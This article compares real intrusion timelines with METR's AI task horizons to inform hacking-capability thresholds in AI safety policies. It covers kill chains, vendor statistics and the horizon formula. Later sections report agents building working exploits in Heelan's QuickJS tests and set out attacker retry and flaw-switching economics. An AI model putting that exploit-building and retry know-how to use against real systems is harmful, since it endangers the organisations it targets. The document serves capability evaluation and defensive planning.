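# Real intrusion timelines and AI task horizon thresholds

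## What do intrusion timelines and AI task horizons measure?

An intrusion is an unauthorised entry into a computer network and whatever the intruder then does there. Security firms publish statistics on how long intrusions last. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 14 days between entry and discovery for the cases that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, worked on in 2025. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI, estimates how long a task an AI agent can complete. An agent is a language model that runs programs, reads the results and decides what to do next. METR (2026) put the figure at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026 that others have since surpassed.

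Intrusion timelines and AI task horizons measure different things, so a 12-hour task horizon doesn't show that an agent falls far short of a 14-day intrusion. The 14 days are calendar time, and the intruder may have spent most of them asleep or working on other victims. The 12 hours measure a task's difficulty by how long a human expert would need to do it, and the agent may finish in a fraction of that time.

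Comparing real intrusion timelines with AI task horizons is relevant to AI developers' safety policies. These policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. Developers can base a threshold for hacking ability on evidence only if they know how much of a real attack a given test result represents.

### One intrusion from start to finish

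Defenders often describe an intrusion as a kill chain, a term from military targeting. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense Informed by Analysis of Adversary Campaigns* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) divides an intrusion into seven stages, drawing on attacks that the writers' employer, the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, observed between 2004 and 2010. They kept the word "chain" because a failure at any stage stops the whole attack.

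In an invented example, a medical supplies distributor lets its staff work from home through a remote-access device at the edge of its network. On 1 March the device's maker announces a flaw and publishes a fix. On 6 March investigators elsewhere record the first attack that uses the flaw. The distributor has still not installed the fix.

A criminal group searches the internet for companies that run the device and puts the distributor on its list (reconnaissance). It prepares an attack tool for the flaw (weaponization) and, in the early hours of 20 March, sends it to the device (delivery). The flaw lets the group's code run (exploitation), the code leaves a lasting way back in (installation), and the device connects to a server that the group controls (command and control). Ten minutes after entry, the group passes its access to a second group that specialises in extortion. After 45 minutes,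 the second group reaches a file server. This is its first lateral movement, a move from one system to another inside the same network.

Everything from there on belongs to the seventh stage, actions on objectives. The second group works on and off for two weeks, studying the network, taking over an administrator's account, copying files and destroying backups. On 3 April it encrypts the servers and leaves a ransom note, which is how the distributor learns of the intrusion.

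According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), attackers most often got in through software flaws, which accounted for 32% of intrusions. In 30% of ransomware cases, the attack began with access gained in an earlier compromise.

The statistics that security firms publish are stretches cut from a story like this one.

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
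| Time to exploit | Disclosure of the flaw, or release of the fix | First known attack with it, on anyone | 5 days |
| Hand-off time | First group's entry | Second group has access | 10 minutes |
| Breakout time | First foothold | First move to another system | 45 minutes |
| Dwell time | Entry | Detection | 14 days |

Time to exploit ends when attackers first use a flaw against any victim, which in this case was two weeks before anyone touched the distributor. It is negative when attackers use a flaw before the fix exists, and Kutscher's estimated mean for 2025 is minus seven days. Both the start and end dates are uncertain. In an older set of flaws that Google Cloud examined, disclosure and the patch were about nine days apart on average, so the choice of starting point alone can change the result by more than a week. Victims also often withhold the date of a first attack or never notice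 it.

Dwell time, the number of days an attacker is present before detection (Reed, 2023), depends as much on the defender as on the intruder. In ransomware cases, the intruder often ends it deliberately by telling the victim, so it often doesn't reflect the intruder's skill or the defender's vigilance. Mandiant found that attackers informed the victim in 44% of such cases, as the extortionists did here.

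The usual source for breakout time is the *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) from CrowdStrike, a security company that tracks criminal and state-backed groups. Its 29-minute average covers criminal intrusions. Some intrusions have no breakout time. Kutscher describes spies who stay on a network device and read passwords as they pass through, so they never need to go further into the network.

A short interval doesn't necessarily mean little work, and hand-off time is the clearest example. Its median fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. According to Mandiant, the first group now often installs the second group's preferred tools during the initial infection, so much of the preparation is finished before the measured interval begins.

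The kill chain gives little detail about how intruders spend their time inside a network, because six of its seven stages come before they do anything of consequence there. The entire fortnight at the distributor falls into the last stage. Investigators therefore also use ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. ATT&CK groups behaviour by tactic, the intruder's reason for an action, and lists the techniques that serve each tactic. It divides the distributor's fortnight into Discovery (working out the environment), Credential Access (stealing account names and passwords), Privilege Escalation (gaining higher permissions), Lateral Movement, Collection, Exfiltration (stealing the data) and Impact.

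The October 2026 version of ATT&CK has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the part that covers company networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month. Texts from before April 2026 have one tactic fewer, because MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment. Investigators can apply the labels in any order and as often as they fit, which is useful because real intruders go back and forth.

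### Three clocks

These figures measure three different quantities. Calendar time is the total time between two events, including waiting. Attack workload is the hours of skilled human labour an intrusion takes. Agent run time is how long an AI agent would take to do the same work.

At the distributor, 14 days (336 hours) passed between entry and the ransom note. Suppose that the intruders worked for 24 of those hours. METR's page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes agents as typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. An agent six times as fast would need 4 hours. The length of the same intrusion would therefore be 336 hours in calendar time, 24 hours in human working time or 4 hours in agent working time.

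The time an agent would save depends mostly on the other 312 hours. If it kept to the same pauses, the intrusion would last 316 hours instead of 336, or 6% less. But people choose many of their pauses. Intruders may stop to sleep, attend to other victims or wait for a holiday weekend. If only 40 hours of the waiting were unavoidable, while large files copied or until an administrator happened to log in, an agent that skipped the other pauses would finish in 44 hours. A human crew working in shifts could finish in 64. In this example, most of the possible reduction in calendar time comes from skipping avoidable pauses, and little comes from the agent's speed.

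### How METR estimates a task horizon

A task horizon is the length of task that an agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%, measured by the time a human expert would need. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. To estimate the human time, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average.

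The current collection has 228 tasks, from one-second decisions to projects of more than 20 hours. In one eight-hour task, the person or agent must speed up a program for testing trading strategies 30-fold. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that METR had no valid timing for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's value instead. Real timings are also noisy, and METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length.

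Next, the agent attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time that a human expert needs for a task, and p(t) is the predicted probability that the agent completes it. The agent's 50% horizon is h: when t equals h the two logarithms cancel, the exponential equals 1, and p comes to one half. The slope b, a positive number, sets how quickly success falls away as tasks get longer. Each doubling of t lowers the natural logarithm of the odds of success by b. METR's software looks for the pair of values h and b that makes the observed successes and failures most likely. (Kwa and colleagues write the logarithm without a base. Base 2 only rescales b and makes it easier to think in doublings.)

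Setting p to 0.8 in the same curve and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, t = h × 2^(−1.386/b), where 1.386 is the natural logarithm of 4, the odds at 80%. An agent with h = 12 hours and b = 0.6 has an 80% horizon of about 2 hours 25 minutes. This is a fifth of its 50% horizon, in line with the four- to sixfold gap that Kwa and colleagues found.

What happens if durations from the distributor's case go into this formula? The 14 days of dwell time give the agent a 5% chance. The 24 hours of labour give 35%, and the 45 minutes of breakout time give 92%. The agent is the same each time, and anyone could reach an alarming or a soothing conclusion by picking the duration to suit. (The first two figures are shaky in any case, because METR regards horizons above 16 hours as unreliable with its present tasks.)

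The right input is the intrusion's longest unsplittable task, meaning the longest piece that an agent must finish without human correction, rather than any of the three. This follows from METR's definition of a task as a coherent piece of work that nobody could trivially divide. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, but hours spent debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault, count as one long task. If the longest such piece at the distributor was the six hours it took to get from the file server to the administrator's account, the formula gives 65%. That figure covers only those six hours, and the rest of the attack has to succeed as well.

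### Whose hours, and what kind of task

METR cautions that its tasks are self-contained and well specified, and that its human comparator resembles a new hire or freelance contractor with little or no prior context. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors real problems from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but not with the maintainers'.

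An intruder starts out as a stranger to the victim's network, so a low-context comparator suits the work of exploring it better than it suits most office jobs. But an extortion crew that has run the same routine on dozens of victims is closer to the maintainer, and the hours it takes could be several times shorter than the task length METR would measure.

A 50% time horizon describes an agent's overall success rate across tasks of that length, not an even chance at each one. METR looked at how GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of a little over two hours, did on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would help an attacker only with the mixed group.

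Human time is also an uneven scale of difficulty. When Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, difficulty for AI barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Horizons also vary with the type of work. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires an agent to operate a computer by looking at the screen. A horizon measured on a mixed set of software tasks is therefore only a rough guide to hacking.

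Finally, the test environments are mostly static. Kwa and colleagues note that no other agent competes with the one being tested, that little changes unless it acts, and that a single mistake has serious consequences in very few tasks. An intruder in a defended network can set off an alarm with one careless step and lose their foothold.

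## How long do intruders stay in a network, and how fast do they move?

Intruders stayed in networks longer in 2025 than in 2024, and they moved faster. The median dwell time in Mandiant's cases rose from 11 days to 14, while CrowdStrike's average breakout time fell from 48 minutes to 29. Both trends can hold because the figures largely describe different intruders. Kutscher, a vice president at Mandiant, says criminals go for immediate impact, while spies and fraudulent employees try to stay unnoticed for as long as they can.

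### Dwell time depends on who notices

Mandiant's staff spent more than 500,000 hours investigating targeted attacks during 2025, and its figures come from those investigations. The staff also record who first noticed each intrusion.

| Who noticed first | All cases | Ransomware cases |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's own staff | 52% | 41% |
| An outside party | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker, by telling the victim | 14% | 44% |

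Victims are getting better at discovering intrusions themselves. In 2024, their own staff discovered only 43% of them. When staff discovered an intrusion in 2025, it took them about nine days, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, a news summary of the full report. When an outsider told the victim, the median was 25 days, up from 11 in 2024.

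Some of that gap may come from the intruders, since victims are more likely to miss stealthy ones, but some of it comes from the victims' own monitoring. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) describes investigators later finding evidence of the attack in victims' logs. During the attack, staff had to piece that evidence together from several unconnected systems. Better monitoring could have shortened dwell time in those cases even if the intruder had behaved the same way.

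Dwell time is a better guide to how long an attacker worked when the attacker reveals the intrusion. An extortionist who announces the attack has usually finished, so the dwell time is an upper limit on how long the job took. Such cases are a minority. Ransomware made up 13% of Mandiant's investigations, so ransomware crews that announced themselves account for roughly 6% of the total. Most of the other announcements presumably came from attackers who stole data and demanded money without encrypting anything.

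At the other extreme, the median dwell time was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies under false identities. These workers gain access roughly when they start the job, so their dwell time is about as long as their employment, and in several cases it exceeded a year. Intrusions that involved BRICKSTORM, a hidden access tool that spies install on network equipment, lasted 393 days on average.

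A change in the mix of cases could by itself produce the rise from 11 to 14 days. Suppose 90 of 100 intrusions are criminal, with dwell times spread evenly between zero and 20 days, and the other ten are espionage cases that all last longer than 20 days. The median is about 11 days. If the mix shifts to 70 criminal and 30 espionage cases, and dwell times within each group are distributed as before, the median rises to about 14 days.

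Mandiant's caseload shifted in this direction, though less sharply. Espionage groups rose from 8% to 16% of the groups it observed, and financially motivated ones fell from 55% to 41%. Mandiant says the median probably lengthened because of the number of espionage and North Korean cases. Kutscher also attributes the increase to intruders getting better at evading defences. Both explanations could be true, and the overall median isn't enough to tell their effects apart.

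### Breakout time

Breakout time starts and ends with an action by the intruder, so it comes closer to measuring speed than dwell time does. According to *Vendor Hype Gives New Meaning to the Term “Zero Trust Security”* (2021), CrowdStrike wanted such a measure because dwell time showed how well companies noticed intruders but didn't break down what the intruders had done.

| Year | Average breakout time | Attackers covered | Fastest case |
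|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | just under 2 hours | all | – |
| 2018 | about 4 hours 30 minutes | all | – |
| 2019 | 9 hours | all | – |
| 2021 | 98 minutes | criminals | – |
| 2022 | 84 minutes | criminals | – |
| 2023 | 62 minutes | criminals | – |
| 2024 | 48 minutes | criminals | 51 seconds |
| 2025 | 29 minutes | criminals | 27 seconds |

The 2021 and 2022 averages come from CrowdStrike's summary of its report on 2022, and the 2023 average comes from CrowdStrike (2024). Hurley (2025), a journalist at IT Brew, reported the 2024 figures, and CrowdStrike (2026) published the 2025 figures.

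The average rose more than fourfold between 2017 and 2019. CrowdStrike attributes this to criminals, who were numerous but less skilled than state-backed groups, becoming a larger part of what it saw, so the rise is not good evidence that hackers were getting slower. Russian state groups averaged just under 19 minutes in the data CrowdStrike gathered in 2018, which was still faster than the average criminal in 2025.

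The average also depends on which attackers are counted within a single year. In August 2021 CrowdStrike put the year's average so far at 2 hours 30 minutes for all attackers and about 1 hour 30 minutes for criminals alone. The 2019 and 2025 figures cover different groups of attackers, so the gap between them doesn't show that intruders became 19 times as fast.

The criminal series since 2021 is more consistent, with the average time falling every year. It was already falling in 2022, before attackers had capable AI agents, so AI can't be the whole explanation. The latest drop is the largest in percentage terms, a 40% cut in the average time, which CrowdStrike describes as a 65% increase in speed.

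These are averages, and a few slow intrusions can raise an average considerably. OODA Loop's *Attacker Breakout Time Now Less Than 30 Minutes* (2021) covers an earlier CrowdStrike report in which the average was 92 minutes. Attackers broke out within the headline's 30 minutes in only about a third of intrusions, so the rest must have averaged more than two hours. A defender who planned around 92 minutes would have been too late for the fastest third.

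The average breakout time also has a selection effect, because it covers only intruders who reach a second system. Suppose four intruders would need 10, 20, 60 and 150 minutes to break out, an average of 60 minutes. If defenders learn to evict every intruder within 45 minutes, only the two fastest break out, and the average drops to 15 minutes even though no intruder has sped up. It is unclear how much of the fall since 2021 has this cause, but better detection would lower the average, as faster attackers would.

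Despite these faults, the series shows how little time defenders have. CrowdStrike used to advise companies to detect an intruder within one minute, have an analyst assess the alert within ten and contain the threat within sixty. At the 2025 average, a criminal would reach a second system in under 30 minutes.

### CrowdStrike turns against its own measure

In February 2026 Adam Meyers, who heads CrowdStrike's work on tracking attackers, called breakout time "the clearest signal of how intrusion has changed". On 1 September the company's chief executive, George Kurtz, told its annual conference that "breakout time is over" (Alspach, 2026, *George Kurtz’s 5 Boldest AI Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026*). Kurtz argued that what the industry had called machine speed was really "human speed with better tools". He said attacks now happen at "inference speed", the speed at which an AI model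 produces its output, and that this leaves defenders no time.

Three days later, Cardiet (2026), who works for CrowdStrike's competitor Vectra AI, wrote in *Five AI attacks. The same three blind spots* that CrowdStrike had retired the metric. Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, had been less definite in his speech, saying that the company would have to come up with another metric and that he didn't know what it would do for next year's report. CrowdStrike's page for the 2026 report still listed the 29-minute average during the conference.

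There is little evidence for his reason. Kurtz gave no average for 2026, and neither did CrowdStrike's (2026) summary of its *Threat Hunting Report*, published the month before. The summary does include individual fast cases, such as a group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. The intrusion at the centre of the speech, in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face, lasted four and a half days, according to Cardiet. Kurtz was also launching a product against AI-run attacks on the day of the speech.

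A better argument for replacing breakout time is that the measure fits fewer intrusions than it used to. It applies only when an intruder lands on one machine and moves to another. In 23% of the incidents that Palo Alto Networks investigated, attackers used outside companies' cloud applications. Someone who logs in to such a service with a stolen password may find all the data they want there and never need a second system.

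### From entry to stolen data

Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' incident-response team, measures a longer interval, from entry to data theft. Its headline figure is 72 minutes "in the fastest cases", four times as fast as a year earlier. The sample was more than 750 major incidents in over 50 countries.

SecureWorld's *The Machine-Speed Mandate* makes clear that the 72-minute figure for the "fastest cases" refers to the quickest quarter of intrusions. The other three quarters were slower, so a defender should expect 72 minutes from a fast intruder, not a typical one. The comparable figure a year earlier was 285 minutes. CrowdStrike reports an extreme case from 2025 in which data began to leave the network within four minutes of entry.

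Attackers are also skipping encryption more often. They encrypted files in 78% of the extortion cases that Unit 42 saw in 2025, down from above 90% in previous years, according to KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026). Skipping this step can shorten an attack even if the attackers work no faster.

Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2026*, dated 1 October, describes the most dramatic change. It says AI has cut from "days to minutes" the time attackers need to find passwords, move through a network and take data out. Coker (2026), in *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*, quotes the phrase without a median or a number of cases, so it can't be compared with CrowdStrike's measurements. "Days" also overstates how long the fastest intruders needed before. In Unit 42's earlier data, the fastest quarter already got from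 entry to data theft in less than five hours.

None of these figures covers a complete ransomware attack. Cardiet cites one that Sophos, a British security company, tracked. The attackers gained access by tricking someone over Microsoft Teams, worked by hand without AI, and deployed their ransomware less than 17 hours later. One case can't establish how long such attacks usually take, but it shows that people can complete one this quickly without AI.

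### What the 22-second hand-off measures

Mandiant's median hand-off time fell from more than eight hours to 22 seconds, the steepest fall in all this data. Under the older arrangement, one group broke in and then offered the access for sale on an underground market. Groups that deliver access straight to a regular partner skip the hours that selling took, so the fall has little to do with faster hacking.

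The second group doesn't necessarily start work after 22 seconds, either. Mandiant notes that such groups can use the foothold "on their own timeline". Help Net Security describes a 2025 case in which the first infection came through a fake browser update, and the second group's hands-on activity began about 70 minutes later. That group went on to destroy backups and deploy ransomware. The defender had those 70 minutes to clean one infected machine before the serious attack began.

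The 22-second statistic also applies to few intrusions, so it isn't the warning time that a typical company gets. Mandiant found one group passing access to another in 9% of its 2025 investigations, up from 4% in 2022.

### Intrusions that nobody counts

Every figure so far comes from intrusions that someone discovered. The figures leave out spies who are still in a network undetected and those who left unnoticed. The longest stays are the most likely to be missing, so the true median for espionage is probably above 122 days, by an unknown amount.

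Even when an intrusion is detected, its start date can be a guess. Companies commonly keep logs for 90 days, but BRICKSTORM intrusions lasted 393 days on average, so the record of how and when the intruder got in is often gone by the time anyone looks for it. Some intruders also clear logs. If investigators have to count from the earliest surviving trace, they will understate how long the intruder stayed.

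Each firm also sees only its own customers, and their findings differ widely. Mandiant found that email phishing fell from 14% of intrusions in 2024 to 6% in 2025. According to Coker, the share of incidents Microsoft saw that began with phishing rose from 7% to 23% between 2025 and 2026. The periods and definitions differ, so both may be right, but either finding alone would mislead a reader about the trend. Technology companies were the largest group of victims in Mandiant's investigations, at 17%, while government was the largest in Microsoft's data, at 27%.

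The way a firm collects its cases affects the timings too. Mandiant and Unit 42 send in investigators once a customer has a serious problem, so they are unlikely to see an intrusion that the customer's own staff stopped in ten minutes. CrowdStrike runs security software on its customers' machines and has analysts watching for intruders, so it can catch them much earlier, including some who would never have led to an investigation. In 2021 it counted more than 65,000 potential hands-on intrusions over the previous year, compared with about 750 incidents in Unit 42's latest report. CrowdStrike's 29-minute average and Mandiant's 14-day median therefore come from different sets of intrusions and don't describe two stages of one typical attack.

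All these companies sell protection, and frightening numbers are good for sales. That doesn't make the numbers false, but it may influence which ones the companies headline. Palo Alto Networks led with the fastest 25% of intrusions, and CrowdStrike with an 89% rise in attacks by groups that use AI. The companies also disagree about AI's role. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks say it is speeding up attacks, whereas Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 a year when breaches resulted directly from AI.

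The figures are also getting old. Mandiant's and CrowdStrike's cover 2025, and Unit 42's end in September of that year. The newer publications from Microsoft and CrowdStrike contain striking cases and phrases but no averages, so typical speed could have changed a lot during 2026 without any of these sources showing it yet.

### Speed and patience

An interval's length limits how much work an intruder can have done only if the work was done during that interval. Breakout time meets that condition reasonably well. In the average 29 minutes, one person could have done at most 29 minutes of live work before reaching a second system, and three people working at once could have done 87. The same reasoning limits live work to 72 minutes per person for getting from entry to stolen data in Unit 42's fast cases, and to 17 hours per person for the ransomware attack that Sophos tracked. These limits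 exclude whatever the attackers built or rehearsed beforehand.

The 22-second hand-off fails the condition, but it does show that criminals can remove almost all of a long delay by reorganising.

Dwell time also sets an upper limit on an intruder's working time, but the limit is too high to be of much use. An intruder could have been busy for most of a 14-day stay or for only three hours of it. In extortion cases the job has an end, so a crew could shorten its stay by working faster or pausing less. The 122 days of an espionage case are mostly waiting. Spies stay because new information keeps arriving, so doing the same work ten times as fast would give them no reason to leave sooner.

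## How quickly do attackers turn a software flaw into a working attack?

Mandiant's average time to exploit fell from 63 days in 2018 to Kutscher's estimate of minus seven days for 2025. The fall is real, but it is a poor measure of how long attackers need to build an attack.

### Mandiant's series

Mandiant counts the days from a flaw's patch to the first known attack. It calls a flaw a zero-day if attackers use it before a patch exists, and an n-day if they first use it afterwards.

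| Period | Average time to exploit | Share of zero-days |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 63 days | 58% |
| 2020–early 2021 | 44 days | 61% |
| 2021–2022 | 32 days | 62% |
| 2023 | 5 days | 70% |
| 2024 | −1 day | – |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) | – |

Duo's *Time-to-Exploit*, a news report on Mandiant's research, gives the averages up to 2022. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* gives the 2023 figures, and Help Net Security gives the 2024 average. The first zero-day share comes from *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020), a study of 60 flaws for Mandiant.

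Zero-days were already the majority of exploited flaws in 2018–2019, which means attackers used most of these flaws before a patch was released. The average was still 63 days because attackers took up a minority of flaws very late. Metrick and colleagues mention a flaw from 2010 that attackers were first seen using in 2019. A single nine-year delay adds about 55 days to the average of a 60-flaw sample.

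A few long-running zero-days have the opposite effect and pull the average down. Suppose attackers first use eight flaws 20 days after the patch and two others 115 days before it. The average is −7 days ((160 − 230) / 10), but the median is 20, and for eight of the ten flaws, IT departments have almost three weeks to install the fix before anyone attacks. If the makers of the other two products had noticed and fixed the flaws after 40 days instead of 115, the average would have been +8 days, even though the attackers were no slower.

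In Mandiant's 2021–2022 sample, for example, attackers were using seven flaws that had no patch, and Mandiant stopped counting days for those at the end of the year. Without that cut-off, the average would have been 20 days instead of 32, according to Duo, although the seven made up less than 3% of the 246 flaws.

A growing number of zero-days can't explain the latest fall. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 100 exploited zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. The fall may instead have happened because attackers used zero-days for longer before anyone noticed, or because fewer n-days had very late first attacks. Late first attacks are also bound to be scarce in recent data, because three years haven't yet passed since a flaw disclosed in December 2025, for example.

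### Other clocks give other answers

VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use, finds a much longer delay. Its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers 495 flaws that the company added to its list of known exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. The report measures the time from a flaw's publication in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, to the earliest evidence of an attack. The median is 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. About 23% of the flaws came under attack on or before the day of publication, 15% within the following month, 32% later in the first year, and 30% after more than a year.

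The two datasets can both be right, because Mandiant reports a mean and VulnCheck a median, and they cover different flaws. Mandiant's analyses for 2021 to 2023 covered flaws disclosed in those years, while VulnCheck includes any flaw newly added to its list, and 11% of these were more than four years old. A third of VulnCheck's flaws were in content management systems, the software behind many websites.

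The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps its own list of exploited flaws. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* puts the median time from a flaw's publication to its listing by CISA at 5 days, down from 8.5, and the mean at 28.5 days, down from 61. The listing may come well after the first attack. CISA also doesn't list every exploited flaw. VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of its 495 flaws against machines that it had deliberately left vulnerable, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61.

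The shortest reported figure is a median of under 24 hours from discovery to weaponisation, which Blake (2026), in *AI Exploitation Window Now Under 24 Hours, Microsoft Finds*, attributes to Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report*. The figure isn't in Microsoft's (2026) opening statement for the report or in Coker's news story. The online summary, Microsoft's *2026 Digital Defense Report* (2026), describes portions of an attack as going "from days to seconds". The 24-hour median is best treated as second-hand until someone identifies its sample and definitions.

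| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Latest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Patch | First known attack | Mean −7 days |
| VulnCheck | CVE entry | Earliest evidence of attack | Median 80 days |
| Rapid7 | CVE entry | CISA lists the flaw | Median 5 days |
| Microsoft, according to Blake | Discovery | Weaponisation | Median under 24 hours |

The last figure, if accurate, doesn't conflict with VulnCheck's 80 days, because an attacker can have a working exploit on the first day and not use it for months.

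### Finding, building and using

Someone has to find a flaw, build an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) and then use it on enough victims to make the effort worthwhile. Mandiant's series records only the date of the first known use, not how long any of this work took.

For an n-day, that date sets an upper limit on building time if the attacker started from the public announcement. According to CPO Magazine, attackers in 2023 exploited 12% of n-days within a day, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. In 2018–2019, long before AI agents could have helped, attackers exploited two flaws within hours of the patch. Attackers may have had better options at the time in the slower cases, so those delays aren't evidence that building was hard. Zero-days have no such limit, since outsiders rarely know when the attacker began.

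Attackers sometimes have little to build because researchers publish proof-of-concept code to demonstrate that a flaw is exploitable. Metrick and colleagues list nine flaws with signs of attacks within two days of such code or a full exploit appearing. Tenable, a security company, found public proof-of-concept code for only 2.6% of the 63,862 CVE entries issued between January 2024 and September 2025. More than half of that code appeared within a week.

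The series also leaves out everything after a flaw's first use, including how many more groups exploit it and what they do with it. In 2025 at least two groups exploited a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, before the July patch, and Help Net Security reports that three more exploited it afterwards. One group used SharePoint flaws to spread ransomware.

### What AI has changed so far

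In January 2026 the security researcher Sean Heelan tested AI agents only on building exploits. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* describes how he gave them a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code. One of his own AI agents had found the flaw, and there was no public exploit to copy. He set six scenarios with different protections and goals, and in some he withheld details that an attacker wouldn't know about a real target. A program checked whether each exploit worked.

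The agents ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Each had ten runs, with a budget of 30 million tokens per run, which cost about $30 with Opus 4.5. Together they built more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four, mostly in under an hour. The hardest scenario took GPT-5.2 just over three hours and 50 million tokens. That run cost about $50, or closer to $150 including the others Heelan was running in parallel.

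QuickJS is a much easier target than a web browser. Heelan estimates that the equivalent parts of Chrome and Firefox are at least ten times as large and complex. The agents used known gaps in the protections rather than inventing new ways to defeat them, though he notes that human exploit developers usually do the same. The three hours are agent run time, and he gives no human times for the scenarios, so the figure can't be read as a three-hour task horizon. Both models have since been superseded, so his results are a lower limit on what current agents can do.

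Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, reviewed Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model in June 2026. It found a jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

VulnCheck's counts also suggest that AI discovery of flaws has had a modest effect so far, and the company concludes that the technology has been overhyped. Anthropic reported 23,019 findings from Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws with AI so that software makers can fix them. VulnCheck traced 126 of these to published CVE entries and only one to real attacks. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general.

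The counts don't fully support that conclusion. People who report a flaw and credit an AI tool generally want it fixed, while an attacker who finds one with AI has good reason to keep it secret. A low exploitation rate may also mean that defenders fixed the flaws in time. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first case in which Google identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes was developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google thinks its discovery of the exploit may have prevented that.

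In VulnCheck's data, roughly 200 new flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, about the same as in its 2024 and 2025 figures. The number of published flaws had grown by 45% in six months. If AI were already making exploits much faster to build in general, more new flaws should have come under attack that soon. The data end in June, so they don't cover attacks that used models released since.

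### Retrying where nobody is watching

A 50% task horizon is more informative for building exploits than for most of an intrusion. Building an exploit is a self-contained job that may take an expert hours or days, and it has a clear test of success. An attacker can do it on a private copy of the software. Heelan contrasts this with work inside a victim's network, where one wrong action can get the agent thrown out.

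Even unlimited retries don't help with flaws that an agent can never exploit. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance, ten attempts would succeed at least once 99.9% of the time. If the agent instead followed the pattern that METR found with GPT-5, it would always succeed on a third of flaws, never on another third, and have an even chance on the rest. Its average for a single attempt would still be 50%, but ten attempts would raise that to only 67%.

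An attacker can get around this by switching to another flaw. With three flaws and ten attempts at each, the chance of at least one working exploit is 96%, assuming success on one is unrelated to success on the others. At $30 a run, all 30 attempts would cost $900. This helps a criminal who will take any victim much more than a spy who needs to enter one particular ministry and may have only one suitable flaw.

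Attackers can retry an exploit on their own copy of the software without alerting the victim. Once they use it on the victim's machine, a failed attempt can raise an alarm, and that machine may have a different version or configuration from their copy. An exploit that works reliably on machines its builder has never seen is therefore more valuable than one that works once in a laboratory.

### Patching takes longer

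Organisations install fixes more slowly than attackers exploit the flaws. Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report* gives a median time to patch of 43 days, according to Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In*. The median was 32 days a year earlier, according to Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch* (2026). Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list, down from 38%. The medical supplies distributor in the invented example, which still hadn't patched after 19 days, would not have been unusually slow.

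Part of the problem is the number of flaws. Simulint reports that organisations had 45% more critical flaws to deal with than a year earlier, and Microsoft counts nearly 40,000 new CVE entries in the first half of 2026. AI-assisted discovery could therefore help attackers even when defenders find the flaws, because every published flaw gives organisations another patch to install and attackers another target until they do.

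Faster exploit building would hurt some organisations more than others. If attackers first use a flaw 15 days after its patch is released, an organisation that installs the patch after 43 days is exposed for 28 days. If AI cut the 15 days to one, that exposure would grow by half, to 42 days. An organisation that patches within three days would go from no exposure to as much as two days. According to VulnCheck, CISA's latest guidance calls for patching the most dangerous flaws in as little as three days, which would still be too slow if an exploit were ready on the first day.

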